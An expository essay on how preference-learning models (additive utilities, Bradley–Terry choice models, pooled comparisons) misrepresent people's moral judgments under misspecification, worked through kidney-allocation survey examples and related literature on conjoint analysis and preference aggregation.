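In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) concludes that maximum likelihood estimates still converge to a definite limit when no member of the model class is correct. The limit is the member of the class closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it may or may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. White credits Berk and Huber with first asking what happens in this case.

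For a single pair of patients, let P be the probability that the person chooses patient A, and let M be the probability that the model gives to that choice. The divergence is

P log(P/M) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − M))

The divergence measures how much better the true probabilities predict the person's answer than the model's do, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when M equals P and positive otherwise. If the person chooses A 73% of the time, a model that predicts 50% has a divergence of 0.11, and one that predicts 39% has a divergence of 0.24.

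A survey contains many pairs. If a share h_k of the questions show pair k, the divergence for the whole survey is the weighted average

D(w) = Σ h_k [P_k log(P_k/M_k) + (1 − P_k) log((1 − P_k)/(1 − M_k))]

where each M_k depends on the weights *w*. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, explains why maximum likelihood minimises this quantity. As the answers accumulate, the average log-likelihood per answer approaches a fixed number for each choice of weights. That number equals −D(w) plus a term that does not depend on the weights. The weights with the highest likelihood are therefore the ones with the lowest divergence. The argument needs some technical conditions, including that a single set of weights has the lowest divergence. According to Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed a monograph by White, some kinds of misspecification prevent even this weaker form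 of convergence.

If some additive function matches the person's choice probabilities exactly, the lowest possible divergence is zero and the learner recovers that function, provided the questions are varied enough. If none does, every set of weights gets some probabilities wrong, and the shares h_k determine which errors raise the divergence most. The learner ends up with the best-fitting weights, which statisticians call pseudo-true parameters. These weights depend on the questions as well as the person.

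Confidence intervals do not reveal whether leaving out interactions has made a learned weight misleading. White shows that the standard tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and the Stanford notes derive a corrected variance known as the sandwich estimator. But the corrected variance describes how far an estimate is likely to be from the weight that fits best within the wrong model. With enough answers, the interval around a misleading weight becomes arbitrarily narrow.

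### One person, three surveys

The effect is easiest to calculate if the person rates patients on a numerical scale and the learner fits the ratings by least squares, which minimises the average squared error. This is the same as maximum likelihood if the ratings contain normally distributed noise. The young-patient chooser's utility is *u* = Y + 2YD, so dependents add 2 for a young patient and nothing for an old one. Suppose a share *p* of the patients in the survey are young, a share *q* have dependents, and the two attributes are independent.

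The additive model has to do without the product YD. Expanding (Y − p)(D − q) and rearranging gives

YD = qY + pD − pq + (Y − p)(D − q)

Substituting this into the utility function gives

*u* = −2pq + (1 + 2q)Y + 2pD + 2(Y − p)(D − q)

The first three terms form an additive model with weights of 1 + 2q for youth and 2p for dependents, and the last term is the model's error. Because Y and D are independent, this error averages zero and is uncorrelated with both attributes, so no other constant or weights would make the average squared error smaller.

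Each learned weight is a feature's average effect across the patients in the survey. Youth adds 1 for a patient without dependents and 3 for a patient with them, which averages 1 + 2*q*, where *q* is the share of patients with dependents. Having dependents adds 2 for a young patient and 0 for any other, which averages 2*p*, where *p* is the share who are young. The table shows the weights that three surveys of the same person would produce.

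| Survey | Young | With dependents | Weight for youth | Weight for dependents | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 93% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 2.8 | 0.2 | 96% |

A researcher using the first survey would report that this person cares more about dependents than about youth. A researcher using the third would report that youth counts 14 times as much as dependents. Both calculations are correct, and the person rated every kind of patient the same way in both surveys.

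The first survey also produces a model that contradicts the person's own ranking:

| Patient | Person's utility | First model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, no dependents | 0 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Old, dependents | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| Young, no dependents | 1 | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Young, dependents | 3 | 2.82 | 2.82 |

The person prefers a young patient without dependents to an old patient with them, by 1 to 0. The first model reverses this order, by 1.62 to 1.02. The reversal happens whenever 2p is greater than 1 + 2q, that is, when the share of young patients exceeds the share with dependents by more than 50 percentage points. The third model keeps the person's order, except that it breaks the tie between the two old patients. But it understates how much dependents matter when both patients are young (0.2 instead of 2).

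### Why a good fit is little protection

The first and third models fit their own surveys better than the second fits its own, although each is off by more than 1.6 points on one kind of patient. In this example, least squares makes the size of the error on each kind of patient inversely proportional to how often that kind appears, so the largest errors affect the fewest patients. In the first survey, the model is off by 1.62 on old patients with dependents, who make up 1% of the survey, but by only 0.02 on young patients without dependents, who make up 81%. The same rule holds if age and dependents are correlated, as long as all four kinds of patient appear.

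Testing the model on new answers from the same survey would not help much either, because the pair that the model reverses would make up only 1.6% of pairs drawn at random from that survey's patients. In a hospital where all four kinds of patient were equally common, it would make up 12.5% of random pairs.

Matching the survey to the patients that the hospital treats gives the additive model with the smallest average error for those patients. This is useful for predicting ratings, but the model can still be wrong about individual patients. If 90% of the hospital's patients are young and 10% have dependents, the matched survey is the same as the first survey and produces the same reversal.

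The weights can also go out of date when the patients change, even if the person's preferences do not. If a hospital fitted the first model and its patients later came to resemble those in the third survey, the average squared error of the predicted ratings would be 2.13, compared with 0.74 from predicting the new average rating for every patient.

Statisticians have described the general problem for ordinary regression. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the best straight-line approximation to a curve depends on where the data lie, so the usual practice of ignoring the distribution of the explanatory variables is dangerous when the model is wrong. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression model of any kind as misspecified for a given quantity if that quantity depends on the distribution of the explanatory variables. If the young-patient chooser's utilities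 were additive, all three surveys would give the same weights.

The definition suggests that a researcher can check the weights by giving some kinds of patient more influence in the analysis, refitting the model and seeing whether the weights change by more than noise would explain. This requires enough answers about the rare combinations, which an unbalanced survey lacks.

### The same calculation with choices

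Most moral surveys ask people to choose between two patients, not to rate them. If a person rated how much better one patient was than the other, and the researcher drew both at random from the same pool, least squares would give exactly the same weights as before. Comparing patients drawn this way doesn't change the averages.

With choices and the Bradley–Terry rule there is no equally simple formula, but we can still find the weights that minimize Kullback–Leibler divergence numerically. For pairs drawn at random from the first survey's patients, the weights are about 1.2 for youth and 1.7 for dependents. For the third survey's patients, they are about 2.6 for youth and 0.1 for dependents.

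The reversal therefore remains. The person would choose an old patient with dependents over a young patient without them 27% of the time, while the model fitted to the first survey predicts 61%. These figures assume unlimited answers, so collecting more would not close the gap. Active learning complicates this further because its method for choosing questions also changes the mix of pairs.

### A straight line through a threshold

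Learned weights can depend on the questions even when no interaction is left out. Suppose someone considers only whether there are any dependents, not how many, and having any adds 1 point. A learner that fits a single weight per dependent has to fit a straight line to points that first rise and then stay level.

If the survey contains equal numbers of patients with 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependents, the average number of dependents is 1.5 and the average rating is 0.75. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the two deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in dependents:

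slope = (1.125 − 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.375) / (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) = 1.5/5 = 0.3

| Dependents | Person's rating | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 |

The person is indifferent between a patient with one dependent and a patient with three, but the model scores the patient with three 0.6 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this difference predicts that the person would choose that patient 65% of the time. The line also gives the only difference the person cares about, between none and one, a value of 0.3 instead of 1.

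The slope again depends on the survey. It is 1 if every patient has either no dependents or one, and 0 if every patient has between one and three. The line fits perfectly in both surveys, so neither researcher would have reason to doubt the model. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes how a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range, where approximations work better, and how two studies that use the same variables and the same model can still estimate different values.

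This error is easier to avoid than a missing interaction, because an additive model can include a separate weight for each number of dependents, from 0 to 3. Separate weights would not help with the young-patient chooser.

### A reversal in voting surveys

The same problem arises in conjoint experiments, where researchers usually report an attribute's average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as how much changing one attribute alters the chance that people choose a profile, averaged over the joint distribution of the other attributes. The weight of 2p for dependents is the same kind of average on the scale of ratings. The value of 1.8 is correct as an average for the first survey, but it is a mistake to apply it to each patient separately.

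*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that such averages may miss important interactions. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, reanalyzes a voting survey by Ono and Burden and suggests that missing them can matter in practice. In the survey, 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of imaginary political candidates who differed on up to 13 attributes. Every value of every attribute was equally likely. Being a woman seemed to make almost no difference to a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points, 95% interval −1.71 to 1.48).

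The equal probabilities produced many candidates with unrealistic combinations of party and policy positions. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the combinations by their frequency in the 115th US Congress, they found that Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women at an advantage. For presidential candidates, the reweighting made little difference because gender interacted little with the other attributes.

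Separating the parties may account for part of the contrast for Congress, since opposite effects in two parties can cancel in an average. Either way, the original average hid an interaction, and the answers had not changed. The result is evidence about the method, but it gives little evidence of how often kidney surveys go wrong, because votes are not moral judgments about patients.

Researchers usually choose equal probabilities. De la Cuesta and colleagues found them in 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. Equal probabilities make interactions easier to detect because no combination is especially rare. But if the researcher then fits an additive model, the weights still depend on the mix of cases, and a balanced survey is only one possible mix. For the young-patient chooser, it gives weights of 2 and 1, which are wrong for both young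 and old patients.

### How wrong an additive model can be

These examples concern particular people. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) ask how bad the errors can be for any person whose preferences meet the mild condition that improving an attribute never lowers the rating. They rescale the person's numerical ratings to run from 0 to 1, and each attribute has a fixed number of levels. The condition strengthens a negative result, because it shows that the model can fail even when preferences are orderly.

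They prove that for some such preferences, the average squared error stays above a positive constant whichever member of the model class the learner picks. This holds whenever there are at least two attributes and at least four levels, and all combinations are equally common. The class is much larger than the class of linear models, because it allows a separate curve for each attribute, products of these curves, and a final curve applied to the total. More data cannot bring the error below the constant, because even the best function in the class has an error above it.

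Kitch and Shah say this error is as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor". The phrase is correct but sounds more alarming than the proof warrants, because the constant they prove is 1/18,432, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 1% of the scale. This is only a guaranteed minimum, and the true worst case may be far larger. A simple additive model of the young-patient chooser has an average squared error of 1/36, or a typical error of one sixth of the scale, when ratings are rescaled to 0–1 and all four kinds of patient are equally common. Their larger class can fit this person exactly by including the product of youth and dependents.

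Their result about ranking concerns additive models with a free curve for each attribute and a final curve for the total, but no products. The proof starts from a table of nine ratings. In kidney terms, the rows could be the number of dependents and the columns the length of the wait, with ratings in tenths:

| | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependents | 1 | 2 | 6 |
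| One dependent | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two dependents | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ratings rise along every row and down every column, but no additive model can reproduce their order. At a medium wait, the first dependent raises the rating from 2 to 5. This range contains the rise from 3 to 4 that the second dependent produces at a short wait, so in any additive model with the same order, the first dependent must add more than the second. But at a medium wait, the second dependent raises the rating from 5 to 8. This range contains the rise from 6 to 7 that the first dependent produces at a long wait, so the second dependent must add more than the first, which contradicts the previous result.

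As in Fishburn's nine-case example, the argument uses only the order, so it also applies to someone who only chooses between two patients at a time. Kitch and Shah extend the table to any number of attributes and more levels, and show that the share of misranked pairs never falls below a constant. In their main construction, this constant is about 1%, while random guessing would misrank about half the pairs. The result is important because the error never disappears, but it does not show that additive models usually rank patients badly.

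In a simulation, Kitch and Shah generated noisy ratings from evaluators who judged two attributes with five levels each. Some evaluators gave a rating that depended only on the lower of two weighted scores, and others multiplied the scores. For both kinds, the error of linear regression stopped falling at about 400 ratings and stayed roughly the same up to 1,000. The error kept falling when the evaluators were linear.

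### When the more important attribute gets the smaller weight

Many researchers compare weights to find out which attribute matters more. Kitch and Shah prove that this comparison can give the opposite of the right answer, even if the ratings contain no noise. In their example, applied to kidney patients, a patient with dependents and a long wait gets a rating of 1, a patient with only dependents gets 0.25, and a patient with only a long wait gets 0, so dependents alone are worth more than a long wait alone. If the survey contains no patients with only a long wait, the linear model fits every rating exactly with a weight of 0.25 for dependents and 0.75 for a long wait.

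This survey leaves out the patients who would expose the error, which could cause trouble for any method. The model also has no intercept, so it must give 0 to a patient with neither attribute. But the weights can be reversed without either feature. Suppose the survey has 100 patients with only dependents, 100 with both attributes and 10 with only a long wait. Kitch and Shah's formula then gives weights of about 0.31 for dependents and 0.63 for a long wait, which are still in the wrong order. The young-patient chooser's first survey produces the same kind of reversal with an intercept and all four kinds of patient.

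A linear model without interaction terms can give different weights to two attributes that a person treats exactly alike. Suppose someone rates patients 1 if they have both dependents and a long wait, and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the patients have waited a long time, 20% have dependents, and the attributes are independent, a linear model with an intercept gives a long wait a weight of 0.2 and dependents a weight of 0.8. Having dependents gets the larger weight, even though it is rarer, because it raises the rating for the 80% of patients with a long wait, while a long wait raises it only for the 20% with dependents.

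Kitch and Shah suggest that leaving out interactions could affect comparisons between groups. They discuss a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues, who used regression weights to compare how much two groups of evaluators cared about novelty and feasibility. They say the true difference could be the reverse of the reported one, but they don't claim to have found that it is. The same caution applies to a survey that compares the moral views of two groups. If one group judged mostly young patients and the other mostly old ones, their weights could differ even if everyone would rate any given patient the same way.

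## Learned weights when considerations are missing

Even when a person's preferences are perfectly additive, the learned weights can be wrong if the learner lacks an attribute that the person uses. The error differs between ratings and choices, and depends on whether the missing attribute is correlated with the ones the learner has.

### A hidden attribute that tracks a shown one

Suppose a doctor rates real patients from their full files. She considers the years of life *x* that each patient would gain and how urgently the patient needs a kidney, *z*. Her utility function is *u* = w₁x + w₂z. The learner gets only *x* from each file.

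The learner fits a straight line to the ratings by least squares. The slope of that line is the covariance of *x* and *u* divided by the variance of *x*. Substituting the doctor's utility function gives

learned weight = Cov(x, w₁x + w₂z) / Var(x) = w₁ + w₂ · Cov(x, z) / Var(x)

The last fraction is the slope of urgency on years gained, which is the average change in urgency per extra year. The learned weight therefore equals the true weight plus the hidden attribute's weight times this slope. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias.

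Suppose the doctor gives years gained a weight of 1 and urgency a weight of 2. The most urgent patients are often the sickest and gain the fewest years, so assume urgency falls by 0.6 on average for each additional year gained. If urgency is missing from the model, the learned weight on years gained is 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2.

| Years gained | Average urgency | Adds for years | Adds for urgency | Average rating |
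|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 15 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The learned weight of −0.2 per year wrongly implies that the doctor slightly disvalues years of life. If two patients were equally urgent and one would gain ten more years, she would rate that patient 10 points higher, but the model would predict a rating 2 points lower. As with a missing interaction, more ratings would not correct the weight, because −0.2 is the actual slope of her ratings against years of life among these patients.

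The bias can also create a weight where the person has none. Suppose a doctor gives no weight to work hours but a weight of 2 to general health, which is missing from the learner's data. If health is 0.1 points higher for each weekly hour of work, the learned weight on work hours is 0.2. The hospital might conclude that she favours people with jobs, and she might sincerely and correctly deny it.

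When several attributes are shown, the same formula holds for each, but the slopes come from regressing the hidden attribute on all the shown ones together. One hidden attribute can therefore distort several weights at once.

### Why choices shrink the weights

If urgency were unrelated to years gained, the slope would be zero and the ratings would give the right weight, though urgency would still scatter them around the line. When the learner uses choices instead of ratings, even an unrelated hidden attribute changes the weights, because the learner can measure utility only relative to the noise in the answers.

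The probit model makes this easiest to see. It uses the normal curve of the Thurstone–Mosteller model, so that a person chooses A over B when the utility difference plus normal noise with a variance of 1 is above zero. Let *v* be the part of the utility difference that comes from the shown attributes and *h* the part that comes from hidden ones. Suppose *h* is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², independently of the shown attributes. The learner cannot separate *h* from the noise, and the two together have a variance of 1 + σ². The chance of choosing A is therefore

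P(A chosen over B) = Φ(*v* / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A learner that assumes a noise variance of 1 ends up dividing every weight by √(1 + σ²), as Wooldridge, in *Binary Response Models*, shows for probit models in general. If the hidden part has a variance of 3, the divisor is 2 and every weight is halved. For example, a person who would choose A 84% of the time if the hidden attributes were equal (*v* = 1) chooses A only 69% of the time over all such pairs.

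When considerations are missing, the learned weights shrink but their ratios stay the same. For example, weights of 0.3 per dependent and 0.2 per year of waiting become 0.15 and 0.1, so one dependent still offsets a year and a half of waiting. But the person's choices look more random than they are, because the learner treats consistent responses to facts it doesn't observe as randomness.

The shrinkage also makes weights hard to compare across people. Suppose two committee members both have a weight of 1 on waiting time, but the other attributes one member uses are hidden and have a variance of 3. The learned weights are 1 and 0.5, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that this member cares half as much about waiting. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, gives the same warning about samples that differ in how much variation the model leaves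 unexplained.

Averaging people's learned weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did with Moral Machine visitors, gives less influence over the collective decision to people who consider things missing from the data. Suppose one person's true weight on an attribute is 1 and another's is −1, so the average should be 0. If the second person's learned weight shrinks to −0.5 because some of their considerations are missing, the average is 0.25.

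Wooldridge says the shrinkage is "Not really" a problem, because the directions and ratios of the weights are right, and so is the average effect of each attribute on the chance of being chosen. I think this is correct for a learner that only has to predict choices from the same attributes. It is less reassuring if a hospital reads the weights as a measure of how much someone cares, or applies the model to two patients it knows to be equally urgent. In the example, the model would give 69% for such a pair, when the right figure is 84%.

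If the hidden attribute is also correlated with a shown one, both errors occur together. If the hidden part is normally distributed around a linear function of the shown attributes, the learned weight is the biased weight from the ratings formula divided by the square root of 1 plus the variance that the shown attributes cannot predict. If that variance is 3, the doctor who values years gained gets a weight of −0.1 on them. The ratios between weights are no longer reliable, because the bias differs between attributes.

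### The logistic rule

The noise in the Bradley–Terry rule is logistic, with a variance of about 3.29. By the same reasoning, the weights should shrink by a factor of about √(1 + σ²/3.29), so a hidden variance of 3 would leave 72% of each weight instead of half. The formula is approximate here because the sum of logistic noise and a hidden part is generally not logistic.

Cramer tested the formula by simulation. He generated 100 samples of 3,000 answers in which two independent attributes and the noise each had a variance of 3.29, then fitted the model without one attribute. The formula predicts that the remaining weight should fall from 1 to about 0.7. It fell to 0.66 when the missing attribute was normally distributed and to 0.61 when it took only two values. But the average effect on the probability barely changed, which supports Wooldridge's point.

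Two-valued attributes are common in kidney surveys. Suppose a hidden one favours A by 2 in half of the pairs and B by 2 in the other half:

| Utility difference from shown attributes | Chance of A if the hidden attribute is equal | Actual chance of A | Difference the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.74 |

The inferred difference is 45% of the true one for the closest pair and 68% for the most lopsided pair. No single set of weights fits all three rows, so the learned weights again depend on which pairs the survey contains, and their ratios are only roughly preserved. A probit learner would have a similar problem with this attribute, since the exact result requires the hidden part to be normally distributed. Cramer reports that in 1983 Ruud found conditions under which every weight shrinks by the same factor, but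 Ruud conceded that these conditions were too restrictive to apply generally.

### When the hidden attribute interacts with a shown one

Suppose the learner does not have the ages of the patients that the young-patient chooser rates. If age is unrelated to dependents, the learner gives dependents the same average weight as before. But it can no longer separate that average into a weight of 2 for young patients and 0 for old ones.

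Learning from choices raises a further difficulty, because a missing consideration can make the weight of an observed one appear to vary. Suppose the chooser also gives 1 point for an extra five years of waiting, and half of all patients are young. Patient A has waited five years longer than patient B, and the two are otherwise identical in the learner's data. If neither has dependents, an unseen difference in age adds 1 point to A's lead in a quarter of the pairs and subtracts 1 point in another quarter. If both have dependents, it adds or subtracts 3 points instead. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the chooser picks A 71% of the time when neither has dependents and 64% when both do.

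Waiting adds exactly 1 point whether or not a patient has dependents, but a learner that looked for interactions would estimate that it matters less for patients with dependents. The hidden interaction between age and dependents causes this apparent interaction between waiting and dependents, so an interaction found in choice data may not be part of how the person decides.

Econometricians call this heteroskedasticity, meaning that the amount of unexplained variation depends on the shown attributes. Wooldridge warns that an attribute's effect on the chance that an option is chosen may then differ in sign from the attribute's weight.

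### Attributes that people infer

The learned weight on dependents was 0.7 instead of 0.3 for the participant who guessed patients' ages from their dependents. The omitted-variable formula again gives this weight, 0.3 + 1 × 0.4, but the slope of 0.4 now describes the participant's beliefs rather than the patients.

Randomising the profiles doesn't remove a slope of this kind. Even if a computer draws years gained at random, if participants assume that patients who would gain many years are less urgent, with a slope of −0.6, their choices will still produce the weight of −0.2.

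The weight of 0.7 for dependents can reverse a choice when the patient with dependents is no younger than the other patient. For example, one 70-year-old might have dependents while another has waited two and a half years longer. At 0.2 per year, the extra wait is worth 0.5. A participant who knew both ages would favour the patient who has waited longer, since 0.5 is more than the 0.3 for dependents. The model favours the patient with dependents, because its weight of 0.7 includes 0.4 for being young, which this patient is not. It would make the same mistake with two 30-year-olds, since both are young and the 0.4 should favour neither.

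People with the same values can also get different weights. A participant who thinks age is unrelated to having dependents would get a weight of 0.3 on dependents, and someone who exaggerates the connection would get more than 0.7. If a later survey added age to the profiles, all of these participants would get 0.3, ignoring noise, and a researcher comparing the two surveys might report that people cared less about dependents than before.

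If someone's guesses vary from one question to the next, they add hidden variation to the choices, and the weights also shrink.

### Pooled answers and the Borda count

A single model fitted to many people's answers usually does not include who gave each answer as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the person's identity as another case of hidden context, their term for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the model. They write mainly about training chatbots on people's comparisons of responses, but their theorem applies to any Bradley–Terry model that gives each option its own score.

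According to the theorem, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count is the number of rivals each voter ranks below that candidate, summed over all voters. An equivalent measure is the average share of people who prefer an option to another drawn at random.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that options with higher fitted scores have higher actual shares of wins. If the model predicted too few wins for some option, raising that option's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, must therefore equal its actual share. The predicted share against a given set of opponents always rises with the option's score, so a higher score goes with a higher actual share. The equality between predicted and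 actual shares goes back to Zermelo, who assumed that the choices really followed the rule, but the proof does not need that assumption.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance (−1), while the other 20% benefit greatly (+10). The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so a model fitted to ratings would score showing it higher than leaving it out. But the choices record only which option each student prefers, not by how much. Because 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, the Bradley–Terry score for showing it is 1.39 lower than the score for leaving it out.

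With two options, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three or more it may not, as another of their examples shows. Here it is with patients as the options:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Patient A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer A to each of the others, but the Borda count puts B first because 90% prefer B to C. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives A only a 46% chance of being chosen over B. If the researchers had replaced the answers to each pair with the majority's answer before fitting, A would have come first. Halpern and colleagues note that many language model developers do this, which changes the voting rule to one that counts how many rivals each option beats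 by majority.

The scores do rank options by average utility if the hidden context makes every option's utility vary around its average independently and in the same way. Moral disagreement often doesn't meet this condition, since people may largely agree about a patient with dependents but disagree sharply about one with a criminal record.

No other method of analysing the choices can solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations that both value option A at 0. In one, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If people always choose the option they value more, both populations split evenly between A and B, so no algorithm can determine from the choices which population made them.

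Noise in people's choices helps a little in recovering average utility, because people who care more choose more consistently. But according to Halpern and colleagues, recovering it is still impossible in general, and the possible loss can be large. They describe a result by Gölz and colleagues for utilities between 0 and 1, where η measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. When η is large, the best option's average utility is in some cases at least about η times the Borda winner's. No rule that uses a single comparison from each person can guarantee a factor below about η/2. These are worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about a typical survey.

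### What this means for pooled moral judgments

The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues comes close to the theorem's conditions, because participants judged every pair and each of the eight kinds of patient had its own score. Its priorities are therefore a Borda ranking of the participants' answers. That may be a defensible way to settle moral disagreement. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options that divide them. But using it is a choice about how to combine people's views, and a researcher who thinks the fit measures a shared opinion may make that choice without noticing.

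The ranking of two patients can therefore depend on which others the survey includes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red wins although a majority ranks blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Halpern and colleagues add that near-duplicates of an existing option can also change the learned scores, so a survey's design could affect the ranking if it includes many similar patients.

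People can also gain by answering dishonestly. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, the scores would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win. This matters more for stakeholders who know their answers will set a policy than for anonymous volunteers.

Most moral surveys fit weights to attributes instead of an unconstrained score to each option, so the theorem holds only approximately. The resulting ranking can be worse than the Borda count's, which never reverses a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear model fitted to pooled comparisons sometimes ranks one option above another that everyone prefers. The model fitted to the young-patient chooser's first survey failed in the same way, even though it used only one person's answers.

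Weights fitted to pooled answers may also fail to describe any participant. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns moral judgments about humanitarian aid, warns that a single model fitted to answers from many cultures could return a rule that no culture holds. For example, suppose half the participants in a kidney survey decide only by dependents and the other half only by waiting time. If the survey treats the two attributes symmetrically, a linear model gives them equal weights. The model then describes someone who trades dependents against years of waiting, which no participant does.

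## How large the errors become

The 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues measure how much prediction accuracy falls when people violate additive independence or complete information. The simulations also test whether active learning still reduces the number of questions needed when the model is wrong.

### The simulated people and the learner

In the basic version, each simulated person has a linear utility function over 3 to 15 attributes. The attributes take values from 1 to 10, and the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. The person answers 5 to 50 pairwise comparisons and always picks the case with the higher utility, so any wrong prediction comes from too few answers or a wrong model.

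The learner fits its linear functions with a support vector machine, which looks for weights that put the recorded answers on the correct side by the widest possible margin. Its only input is the difference between the two cases on each attribute.

The main measure is accuracy, the share of 1,000 new comparisons for which the learned weights correctly predict the person's answer. A second measure, the distance between the learned and true weights after rescaling, showed similar trends. Each result is an average over 50 simulated people.

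The people who violate the assumptions include those who choose with a decision tree, those who multiply attributes together, and those who use attributes the learner does not have.

### How active learning picks a question

Active learning tries to choose questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. Suppose a person cares only about dependents and waiting time, and earlier answers show that one dependent offsets between 1 and 5 years of waiting. The learner can ask the person to choose between two patients, one of whom has one more dependent but has waited three years less. Either answer halves the range. A six-year gap would add no information, because the earlier answers already settle which patient the person would choose. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow the range from four years to about a day and a half, if the profiles could state waiting times that precisely.

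With more attributes, the range becomes a set of possible weight combinations, called the version space. Finding the question that halves it is difficult, so one of the two methods in the simulations uses a shortcut. It generates 1,000 random pairs, uses the current weights to calculate each pair's utility difference, and presents the pair with the smallest difference. With weights of 0.3 per dependent and 0.2 per year, it would select a pair in which one patient has two more dependents and the other has waited three years longer, because the utility difference is zero.

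The other method is Bayesian. It keeps a probability for every possible utility function *f* and chooses the question with the highest expected information:

expected information = H(answer) − average over *f* of H(answer, given *f*)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty and equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's utility function.

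Suppose there are only two possible utility functions, both equally likely. On one question, both give patient A a 50% chance. On another, one gives A 90% and the other gives A 10%. The average prediction is 50% both times, so the first term is 1 bit for each question. But the first question provides no information about which function is right, while the second provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The Bayesian method distinguishes these questions, but the shortcut does not, because it depends only on how close the current prediction is to 50%.

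### What happened to accuracy

| Simulated person | Accuracy of the linear learner | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, nothing hidden | No violation | Both methods were better in every case |
| Decision tree | Lower when attributes had many values than when they had two | With many attributes, the Bayesian method was slightly better after 30 comparisons; with few, both methods were similar or worse |
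| Products of attributes | Fell as the number of products grew | Both methods could be better after 30 comparisons if products were much rarer than attributes |
| Hidden attributes | Fell as more attributes were hidden | The advantage after 30 comparisons shrank as more were hidden |

Active learning therefore keeps its advantage when the model is only slightly wrong, but the advantage shrinks or disappears as the model gets worse. Keswani and colleagues say that active learning neither helps nor harms when modelling errors are large. This fits most of these results, though not quite those for the small trees.

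They present the accuracies as graphs, but the design itself gives some idea of the sizes. If all attributes matter about equally and vary independently, a learner with perfect weights for the attributes it has would still predict only about

1/2 + arcsin(√*s*)/π

of the choices correctly, where *s* is the share of attributes it has. The formula gives the chance that the visible part of the utility difference favours the same patient as the whole, treating both as normally distributed.

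| Hidden attributes, out of ten | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 75% |

The first hidden attribute does the most damage. Hiding one in ten costs 10 percentage points, while hiding half of them costs 25.

The interactions in these simulations may be milder than they sound. When two independent attributes take values from 1 to 10, a linear function can reproduce 88% of the variation in their product. For two independent yes-or-no attributes that are each present half the time, like youth and dependents in a balanced survey, it can reproduce 67%. A linear learner can fit much of a product of large positive numbers with its ordinary weights, so the simulations probably understate the harm from an interaction like the young-patient chooser's.

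The trees may have the opposite problem. Someone who only checks whether one attribute is above a threshold is indifferent in at least half of random pairs. Under the paper's definition of responses, the simulation records a tie as a choice of the second patient. But a linear model without a constant term reverses its prediction when the patients swap places, so it gets about half of these ties wrong. For an attribute with ten values, these mistakes alone limit accuracy to 80%. Part of the error with trees therefore comes from answers that expressed no preference.

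### Why a wrong model asks the wrong questions

An active learner uses its model both to choose questions and to interpret answers. Because this learner's model uses only the differences between patients, it treats a pair of 30-year-olds who differ only in having dependents the same as a pair of 70-year-olds who differ in the same way. Neither method therefore has a basis for asking the young-patient chooser about both pairs and comparing the answers.

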